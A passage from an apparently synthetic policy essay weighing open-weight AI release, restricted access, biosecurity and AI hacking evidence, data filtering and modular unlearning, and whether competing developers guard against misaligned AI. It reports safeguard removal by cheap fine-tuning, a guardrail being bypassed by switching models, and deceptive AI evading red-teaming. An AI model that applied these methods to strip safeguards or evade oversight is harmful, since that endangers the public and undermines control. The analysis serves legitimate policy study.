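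By July 2026 the two sides had moved closer together. Writing for Anthropic, Amodei said that whether open models add risk "is something that should emerge from testing" before release, for open and closed models alike. He accepted the critics' question but wanted developers to answer it before releasing a model. Because he also wanted a government to be able to act on the answer, the critics' worry about who decides remains.

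Kapoor and colleagues' reassuring result on security flaws depends on defenders continuing to have better access to the best tools than attackers do. Anderljung and colleagues had made much the same point in 2023. Two years after Kapoor and colleagues' paper, the leading companies began deciding for themselves which defenders would get that access.

### Restricted release in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't put it on general sale, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the Linux Foundation and a few others, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. About 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical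 software were given access for the same purpose.

OpenAI instead restricted access to some of GPT-6 Astra's functions. When it began releasing the model in September, it planned to give ordinary subscribers a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers.

The companies drew up these lists themselves. No American statute specified whom they had to admit, or required them to publish their criteria or let rejected applicants appeal. Anthropic's choices mostly make sense, since a flaw in Windows or Linux affects far more people than one in a small firm's website. But those choices also gave an early advantage to some of the world's richest companies, including a cloud provider that competes with Anthropic and rents it computing power. The security companies on the list could offer their customers something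 that smaller rivals could not. This is the concentration that critics describe, and it happened without the licensing they oppose.

Vance's complaint that businesses were being refused tools to defend themselves is therefore partly right. Excluded businesses still benefit if Microsoft uses the model to repair Windows, because they receive the update too. They benefit much less if they run software written for them alone, which no admitted company has any reason to check. A hospital or water company with old custom systems may well be in that position, as may many foreign governments.

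Hendrycks and colleagues propose a more open alternative in which developers check who their customers are. A virologist who proved a legitimate need could use functions that the public can't, and would lose that access after trying to misuse the model. This would admit far more defenders than a list of partners. But the proposal would keep safeguards on new anonymous accounts and let developers remove them for business customers, so an independent security researcher might still get access later than a large bank. A rule that required public criteria and allowed appeals would treat outsiders more fairly, though some body would have to hear the appeals.

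### What a few months can buy

All of these restrictions are temporary, because open-weight models have lately caught up in about four months on average, though perhaps more slowly in hacking. Anthropic itself says distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.

Suppose that a four-month restriction keeps a capability with five holders instead of a thousand, again with q at 0.1% a year. It avoids a risk of about 28% during those months. When it ends, the risk is 63% a year, the same as it would have been without the delay, unless defenders have used the time to prepare. If they can by then block nine attacks in ten, the risk is under 10% a year, and that improvement lasts after rivals catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same limited claim, writing that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives governments time to strengthen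 infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

Whether four months is long enough depends on what needs fixing. Browser makers can repair a flaw and update most users within weeks. The computers that run power grids and water systems sometimes go unrepaired for years, because operators can't easily switch them off or the supplier has gone out of business. A short restriction therefore makes sense for common software but does little for old infrastructure. Against a new virus, Amodei expects defenders to need several years even in the best case, so governments would have to hold back models that are dangerous in biology for years. Rules that bound only American companies couldn't achieve that. Amodei says pre-release testing would have to be global and include China, which he thinks might agree because it has no interest in bioterrorism either.

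Restricting a closed model stops making sense once an open model can do the same things. Attackers can download the open model, so refusing a hospital access to the closed one only denies the hospital the better-supported version, while the developer still decides who gets it.

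## Does attack's advantage over defence justify restriction?

A thousand people able to mount an attack pose little danger if defenders can stop nearly all of them. The case for keeping AI capabilities in few hands depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. A letter supporting open-weight models, signed by many technology companies in July 2026, claimed that broad access helps defenders more. Amodei, replying for Anthropic, thought it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more. The evidence differs so much between biology and computer security that neither claim holds for AI in general.

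### How the balance shifts

The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of carrying out an attack and of defending against it. Military scholars have often expressed it as a ratio of spending. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border does little because an attacker can go round it, so building the second half adds much more protection than building the first.

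They applied the idea to *zero-days*, software flaws that attackers know about and the software's makers don't. Suppose a program has N flaws, and that attackers find A of them while defenders, searching independently, find and fix D. Each flaw the attackers find has a (N − D)/N chance of having escaped the defenders, so the number they can use is on average

A × (N − D)/N

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws.

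| Case | Attackers find | Defenders find | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both search a little | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Both search harder | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Both find nearly everything | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| Both find everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Only defenders have a better tool | 10 | 90 | 1 |
| Only attackers have a better tool | 90 | 10 | 81 |

When attackers and defenders improve together, attackers gain at first but defenders gain later. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect AI tools that find software flaws to produce this pattern, with two qualifications. Attackers and defenders who use similar tools will tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders. But if programmers introduce flaws faster than defenders can find them, defenders never reach the later stage that favours them.

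This pattern appears when a defender wins wherever it has full cover and can eventually provide full cover everywhere, which isn't true for every kind of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence qualifies, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship can use only so many at once, so bigger arsenals on both sides favour the attacker. They left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their reasoning suggests why biology is worrying. Full cover would require a defence ready against each pathogen that someone might make, and nobody can list those in advance. Defences that work against almost any airborne infection, such as cleaner indoor air, come closer to full cover.

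In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok drew a more reassuring lesson from history, using a graph that shows no long-run trend in the rate of deaths in conflict. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. A country that an invader can overrun in a week may well lose fewer people than one that holds out for years.

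Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and computers then install the fix automatically, so publishing the flaw usually helps defenders if the software's maker gets a head start. Knowledge about making pathogens is more likely to help attackers, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine. Nuclear engineering favours attackers even more, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

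Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that AI often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, that no software update can change. Criminals have already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone.

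A common objection to withholding research is that somebody else will publish it anyway. When OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that the delay was pointless. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this possibility and ask what they would want the whole field to do. That advice is reasonable for a field that can agree on a norm, but much less useful to a government whose rules don't bind foreign developers. They also leave out every benefit of openness other than security, so a publication could fail their test and still be worth making.

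### Biology

Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone weaponise a dangerous virus quickly and with widely available materials, while defenders would need years. For comparison, he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production. American regulators authorised the first of those vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and much of the world waited far longer for doses.

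A hypothetical outbreak shows how much those months matter. If it starts with 100 infections and the total doubles every week, it reaches about 105 million after 20 weeks. If masks, cleaner air and caution stretch the doubling time to three weeks, the total after 48 weeks is about 6.6 million. Real epidemics don't grow so regularly, but a vaccine that arrives in month eleven can't be the only defence.

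Better AI may not remove attack's advantage over defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a protein-prediction model that might fail to find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker model. Research on the overall balance is thin, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on one study for its claims that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

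The speed of an attack matters only if AI helps people who couldn't otherwise carry one out. The largest public test of this is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a laboratory to work alone on five tasks. Together the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Half the participants could search the internet but not use AI. The other half could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off.

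Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance easily explains. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 40% to succeed with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't show that AI made no difference.

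The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The volunteers with AI also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Amodei has claimed that Anthropic's models might have doubled or tripled an amateur's chances by mid-2025. The interval includes a doubling but not a tripling, though Anthropic was describing particular areas of weapons work and not these tasks.

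The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, became available only about two weeks before the end. Novices with more time, or people with some training, might also get more out of the same models. In other ways the work was easier than an attacker's, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, which had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

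The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had tested more than 30 systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, reached a more alarming result. People without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus if they had AI as well as the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The two results are compatible, because writing a plan is different from carrying it out. Hong's volunteers in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

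Developers have more recent evidence about their own models, but also a commercial interest in how others see it. In June 2026 Amodei treated the danger to cybersecurity as proven and wrote that biological risks "may soon follow". His company's safeguards are a selling point, so it has little reason to understate the danger, yet he still placed the biological risk in the future. The delay in defending against a new virus is well established, but public evidence that AI already enables amateurs to make one is much weaker.

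### Cybersecurity

The evidence on hacking is stronger. AISI measures the longest hacking task a model can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the eight months it had estimated the previous November. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests could not measure its limit.

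AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six, and also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, that no model had finished before.

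The simulated networks were easy targets because each model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation. Sceptics also argue, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. That was a fair point in June, though a few weeks without one is not much evidence. In July, OpenAI's own models attacked a real company, breaking into Hugging Face.

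These results mean that poorly defended networks are becoming cheap to break into. The methods also spread quickly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight models perform like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, a gap that was six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that open-weight models also cost much less to run and that users can easily get round their safeguards.

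Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a partial exception. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models, which fits Amodei's claim that China lags in this area. But K3 helped the testers with attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and an attacker may prefer a weaker model that never refuses.

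Recent models help defenders too. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in using them to find flaws, and it urges organisations to improve their basic security now. A developer that gives a strong model to the makers of widely used software before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, moves them towards the row of the table in which attackers can use only one flaw.

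Organisations that don't patch get none of this benefit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defenders' long-run advantage depends on companies investing in defence. A small hospital with old software and no security staff is closer to the row where attackers can use 81 flaws. Restricting the best models gives it some time, but it can't use that time without money or help. In cybersecurity, the balance supports a short head start for defenders, followed by wide access once attackers have a good enough open model. That is close to what Vance asked for when he complained that businesses couldn't get the newest models.

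### Building defences instead

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that asking which side the balance favours may not be very useful, because the sensible goal is to push it towards defence either way. Vitalik Buterin has built a political programme on a similar idea. He advocates decentralisation and became wealthy from it, having co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain network designed to have no central operator.

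In November 2023 Buterin proposed *d/acc*, short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. He accepts that some technologies are dangerous, but he thinks societies where defence is easy tend to be freer, because people there have less need of a powerful protector and less to fear from a conqueror. He therefore wants governments, donors and engineers to speed up the technologies that protect people. These include air filtration, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines in biology, and secure hardware and software that programmers can mathematically prove correct in computing. An air filter, for example, protects everyone in a room regardless of which AI model an attacker used, and people can install one without a licence.

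Buterin's programme is less open to the charge of concentrating power than restriction is. It still needs a state to fund things like disease monitoring and vaccine stockpiles, which few private buyers will pay for, but the state doesn't decide who may build a model. In January 2025 he also wrote that if legal liability proved too weak, he would favour a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency. It would work on every large installation or none, so officials couldn't exempt those they favoured.

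Advocates of restriction mostly support the same defences as Buterin, but they think dangerous models will arrive before enough defences do. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to use the time gained from restriction to strengthen infrastructure. Amodei wants regulators to approve drugs faster than the usual seven or eight years, partly because this may help against biological attacks. Nielsen gives some support to both sides. He argues that the danger of a technology depends on the order in which people build things, such as whether a missile shield comes before or after the missiles. But he also thinks some weapons may be impossible to defend against, so that the only protection is not to develop them.

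Critics of d/acc add that defensive technology doesn't always make people safer. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites anti-ballistic missiles, which can make nuclear rivals less secure by threatening their ability to retaliate. It argues that peace depends more on statecraft than on inventions, but makes a partial exception for biotechnology. The exception makes sense because cleaner air in one country's schools doesn't threaten another country. In computing, defensive tools can also help attackers, since a program that finds flaws to fix works equally well for finding flaws to exploit.

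Buterin's case is therefore strongest in biology, and so is the case for restriction. Filters and disease monitoring will take years to install, and governments that neglected them after Covid-19 may neglect them again. Until they are in place, it seems reasonable to hold back a model that tests show can help an amateur obtain a pandemic virus, though the reason for doing so will weaken as these defences are installed.

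### How much restriction biology supports

The argument from biology applies to only a small part of what a frontier model can do. The developer of a closed model can make it refuse dangerous biological requests without limiting its other uses. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this reliably, since users can remove the refusals. Unless the developer can keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model, a rule meant to restrict that knowledge also restricts publication of the whole model, including its ability to write code or translate. The rule therefore mainly limits public access, which is what Howard and Konwinski care about most.

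Compute thresholds already miss some capable small models, and they suit this danger especially poorly because a small model trained mainly on biological data might be more dangerous than a far larger chatbot. Testing models for dangerous biological abilities is a better fit, which counts in favour of the testing that Amodei proposes. But his proposal also covers three other dangers, and each needs its own evidence.

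Governments could also control the physical steps. Hong's volunteers struggled even though the researchers gave them a laboratory, which an attacker would have to find. Screening DNA orders and securing the machines that make DNA would hinder attackers whatever model they used, including open models that nobody can recall. Howard and Bostrom, who agree on little else, both favour such controls. The controls would be less useful if future models helped people get round the screening, so there is still a case for testing models, but less has to depend on it.

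A restriction justified by slow defences should end when the defences catch up. An ordinary licensing system does not end automatically when that happens, and the agency running it has reasons to keep it going. The FRONTIER Act's renewable 90-day emergency orders come closer to what the argument supports, though for a biological danger the Secretary of Commerce might have to renew one many times.

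## Which open-weight releases do safety advocates accept?

Most safety advocates say they would leave nearly all open-weight models alone and hold back only the few with dangerous capabilities. That fairly describes how the main proposals would treat the models most people download. The claim is harder to defend for frontier models, because a test that applies equally to open and closed models can still block mainly the open ones.

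### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's answer

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 alarmed officials in Washington. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly distilled American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions (Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that companies selling closed models stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones.

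Two days later, technology companies published a letter defending open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Amazon, which some reports had counted among the holdouts. Baker's investment firm and both companies Konwinski co-founded also signed. Google and OpenAI signed late, after the press had focused on their absence, so within days OpenAI went from warning about open models to defending them. Many signatories would profit from open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them, and cloud companies, which rent those chips out.

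The signatories argued that open models cut costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admitted "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of weights after release and modified copies are hard to trace. But they wanted policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms.

Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed a narrower ban on American businesses using Chinese models. He acknowledged that it would protect companies like his from competition, but said it would do nothing about terrorists or hostile governments because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for keeping advanced chips from China,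 cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed two claims, which he worded more strongly than the signatories had. He denied that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories had written that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use.

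An incident that month supports the signatories' argument about defence. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, it first tried a commercial closed model, but the model's guardrails blocked the work. It then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu AI, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. One case can't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models overall. But a hospital or a power company could run into the same guardrails during an attack, and an open model would let it get around them.

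### Differences among advocates

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out the most careful version of the advocates' position in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They thought that open release had brought large net benefits for most software and AI, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. But they expected some models in the near future to be too dangerous to open, "at least initially". Such a model might become safe to release later, as society's defences and the methods for making models safe improved.

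Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess, before publishing a model, how outsiders might retrain it, and to consider releasing it in stages or giving researchers special access instead. They asked developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to agree on which parts of a model to publish and when. When the stakes were high enough, governments would enforce safety measures through liability, fines or licences.

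They also saw that, under their own alternative, a company that chooses which researchers get access will probably favour those who serve its market interests, and may shape what they can study through the permissions it grants. They suggested having a body with members from outside the company handle requests, and formally consulting the public on decisions with large effects, including decisions about access. Konwinski would recognise the problem but would probably prefer to have the weights.

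Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists to warn about AI, leads the many experts who write the International AI Safety Report, which describes risks without recommending policies. The 2025 edition, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), credited open weights with letting researchers around the world improve models and fix their flaws, but warned that release is irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* added that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so an open release can make other companies' products less safe.

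Some people who want frontier rules are more relaxed about open models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who volunteer. He judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but said this could change with the next generation. In 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department similarly found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that the agency recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open models and act if necessary.

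Other advocates are much stricter. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an agreement against publishing models with expert virology skills, which they do not present as only an initial measure, and Sanders and Casar's pause would leave no new frontier weights to publish. An advocate who says "we accept most releases" is therefore not speaking for all safety advocates.

Nearly all safety advocates would accept the release of small models, which make up much of what people use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face are about 400 times larger than others, and argued that it makes little sense to judge them all as one category.

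### Why equal tests weigh unequally

The publisher of open weights can't monitor their use or recall them, and others can remove the safeguards cheaply. One group of researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Closed models are vulnerable too. Another group stripped the protections from one through its developer's fine-tuning service, but that developer could have fixed or closed the service.

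Suppose a test misses a dangerous capability in a closed model, and the developer withdraws the model after two months, when it notices people misusing it. If the model had been open, the copies might have remained useful to attackers for two years, until defences improved. At the same monthly rate of harm, the open release would do twelve times as much damage. A regulator who tolerates the same expected harm from both would have to make the chance of a missed danger twelve times smaller for the open model, which would require longer or stricter tests.

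The phrase "the same tests" in Amodei's proposal also has two possible meanings. A regulator could test each model as its developer offers it, or test what the model can do without any protections. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons such as pathogens, and it sold the model with extra protections. Under the first kind of test, Claude can pass because of its protections, while an equally capable open model fails because users can remove them. Under the second, both fail, and Anthropic can't sell Claude either. Amodei did not choose between these meanings in his July statement, but only the first would let his company carry on roughly as it does now.

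Experts on open models already favour separate tests for them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the decentralisation of power among the benefits of open weights, and says that a worst-case assessment must examine what a model can do after malicious fine-tuning. This requirement is sensible, since attackers will fine-tune open models, but it also makes an open-weight developer responsible for what others might later train the model to do.

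### Safeguards that survive release

The tests would be a more equal burden if developers could publish models that lacked the dangerous knowledge from the start. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked mainly at the open-source group EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, tried this by filtering training text. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. In one version, a small AI classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text, and on the unfiltered text for comparison.

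The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and much worse on questions about dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models remained resistant, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, generally failed within a few hundred steps.

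O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly manage thousands more. Their own attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. They think good data may be the real obstacle for attackers, since the harmless stand-in they used and its tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. A filtered model could also use dangerous information that someone pasted into the conversation. An additional safeguard reduced this problem, but no model withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied text. The models were small, and the tests used multiple-choice questions, not laboratory work.

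The "modular training" that Amodei mentioned in his statement is a variation on this idea. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small removable module to a model for each sensitive subject. Text about virology always trains the virology module but only sometimes trains the rest of the model, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. Deleting the module removes that knowledge. One training run with four modules yields 16 versions of the model. In tests on models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the method worked almost as well as filtering, and the gap between having a module and lacking it grew with model size.

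Roland and colleagues ran a much gentler test than O'Brien's of how well the removal would survive an attacker. They fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens, one six-hundredth as much text. They say an attacker with substantially more data or computation should be expected to recover some of the knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says that no Claude model uses the method. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Hacking looks hard to separate, because a model that writes excellent software already knows most of what it needs to attack software. The cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, which cover only a small part of that skill.

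If the method worked at full scale, a developer could publish a model without its virology module and keep the complete version for vetted laboratories. The public would get the model's coding, translation and nearly all its other abilities. The company would still decide which laboratories to trust, so the charge that it controls access would still apply, but only to a few subjects.

### When a test becomes a ban

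Critics reply that none of this matters if the law requires a guarantee that nobody can give. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while seeking to ban whatever makes the models good, and noted that it has never released an open-weight model. Iaso (2026), a software developer, made a similar accusation in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, a response to the same Anthropic statement. They have a case, because most of the strongest open models come from Chinese developers, and chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would slow those developers down. Besides a power to block releases, Anthropic wants fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*.

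Whether the test amounts to a ban depends on what a developer has to show. If it must prove that no amount of fine-tuning could make the model dangerous, no capable open model will pass, since O'Brien and colleagues could not prove that even for a small one. If it only has to show that the model adds little risk beyond that of models already available, it has a reasonable chance. An American company could then publish a model about as capable as one a foreign company had already published. Until testing is global, as Amodei says it must be, a strict American test would mainly stop American open models, leaving the public to choose between closed American models and open Chinese ones.

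The answer also depends on the threshold. In June Amodei proposed one based on training computation, which would exempt Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 if set at California's level. In July he wrote of "sufficiently capable" models, which could include K2.5, but someone would have to decide which capabilities count.

Deciding what to filter out is hard. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the decision by using an existing set of biology questions to define what is dangerous, and they say that real rules would leave grey areas for people to exploit. One of the six topics in that set is viral vectors, which doctors use to deliver gene therapy. A stricter filter protects more people from attackers but makes the open model less useful to a hospital laboratory. Ball calls the choice a matter of both technical expertise and politics, and thinks a system of AI governance exists partly to make such choices.

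The companies involved are badly placed to decide where to draw the line. Anthropic gains if the line is low enough to catch its open competitors, and many of the letter's signatories gain if it is high. The signatories want rules to respond to demonstrated harm. That works for fraud or fake images, where a government can see the damage and then act, but not for a pandemic virus, because the first demonstration could kill millions and the weights would already be public. An independent body could draw the line using published criteria, and could be required to say which existing models it had compared with the new one. It would also have to revisit its refusals. Seger and colleagues' phrase "at least initially" matters only if somebody has a duty to check whether the danger has passed, because a company that sells the closed alternative has no reason to check.

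## Would many competing developers protect against misaligned AI?

When Sam Altman and Elon Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015, they planned to give its work away. A journalist asked whether that might empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most humans are good and can collectively contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought a single AI far more powerful than everything else would be worse, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong.

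His answer works better against malicious people than against a *misaligned AI*, a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Safety advocates reply that extra developers give little protection if none of them can make a powerful system safe. Critics of concentration answer that relying on one developer means trusting it never to make a serious mistake. The dispute depends partly on whether aligned systems can contain a misaligned one, and on how often different developers' systems would go wrong together.

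### The most careless developer

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Altman within days in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a 1920s elite so afraid of one country monopolising the atomic bomb that it invents a bomb anyone can build from car parts and sends the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but a small mistake in building the bomb blows up half the world, so everybody is soon dead.

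The parable represents a race between a careful developer that spends years testing and a careless one that doesn't. The careless one is faster, so the best hope is that the most capable researchers join the careful one and give it a long lead. If the careful developer publishes its discoveries, the careless one can copy them and skip the tests.

Alexander assumed that AI might go from animal-level to superhuman ability very quickly, and that controlling such a system would be hard. He agreed that if progress were slow and control easy, sharing AI would stop a sole owner from gaining too much power. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, accepted much the same reasoning in a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as advanced AI drew closer, but that sharing everything was the right short-term strategy because it helped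 with recruitment.

People who worried about AI risk disagreed from the start about whether many competing developers would protect against misaligned AI. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that many of them feared concentrating the power to create an advanced AI and choose its values. Replying to Alexander, Hibbard (2016) wrote in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that he wanted public opinion to be overwhelmingly against secret, large-scale AI projects.

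Alexander has since moved some way towards them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, he is neutral about open-weight models. In 2015 he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and let anyone who got them become a frontier developer. Training turned out to need so much computing power that people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the open ones. If closed developers learned to make their systems safe, those systems would have about six months to warn people about a dangerous open model and prepare for it.

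Alexander says that nobody, including the big companies, currently knows how to align AI, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals people intend. This weakens one argument for restricting open models, which is that restriction would leave AI with people who can control it.

### Less time for safety

Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that a close race also takes away safety options that a developer with a large lead would have. Some safety work may be possible only once a system is nearly finished. In his example, that work takes six months, so a developer with a year's lead can stop to do it, but one with a month's lead would lose first place to a less careful rival. A safety measure that makes the system much slower creates the same problem. If enough rivals are close behind, Bostrom expects at least one of them to go ahead without adequate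 safeguards, and he thinks a larger group would find it harder to agree to wait.

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months, less than the six months in his example. A leader that slowed down would have some protection, because followers who learn by copying its models would slow down too. But OpenAI and Anthropic have the money and staff to advance without copying each other, so neither could count on the other falling behind. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a post from OpenAI's early years, argued that a credible competitor made Google's DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone.

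Bostrom also suggested that rival developers hold each other's stock or set up joint research ventures, because developers who expect to share in the gains whoever wins have less reason to hurry. This is awkward for safety advocates, since a few large companies that own parts of each other and agree to slow down would look a lot like the cartel that Vance warned about.

### Checks from outside

Howard thinks centralisation makes AI less safe because it creates a single point of failure and strengthens the profit motive for taking risks. Konwinski argues that "safety is error correction", and that medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that one organisation typically spends less on red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find their faults) than many organisations would combined, so a deceptive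 AI would have a better chance of fooling it.

Bostrom accepts part of this argument. He suspects that developers deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get clearer feedback on whether a system works than on whether it is safe. Outsiders might correct that bias, and since safety benefits everyone, they may also be more willing than the developer to work on it. He thinks developers should almost always share safety techniques and information about risks, but that sharing source code and scientific discoveries could make the race between developers closer.

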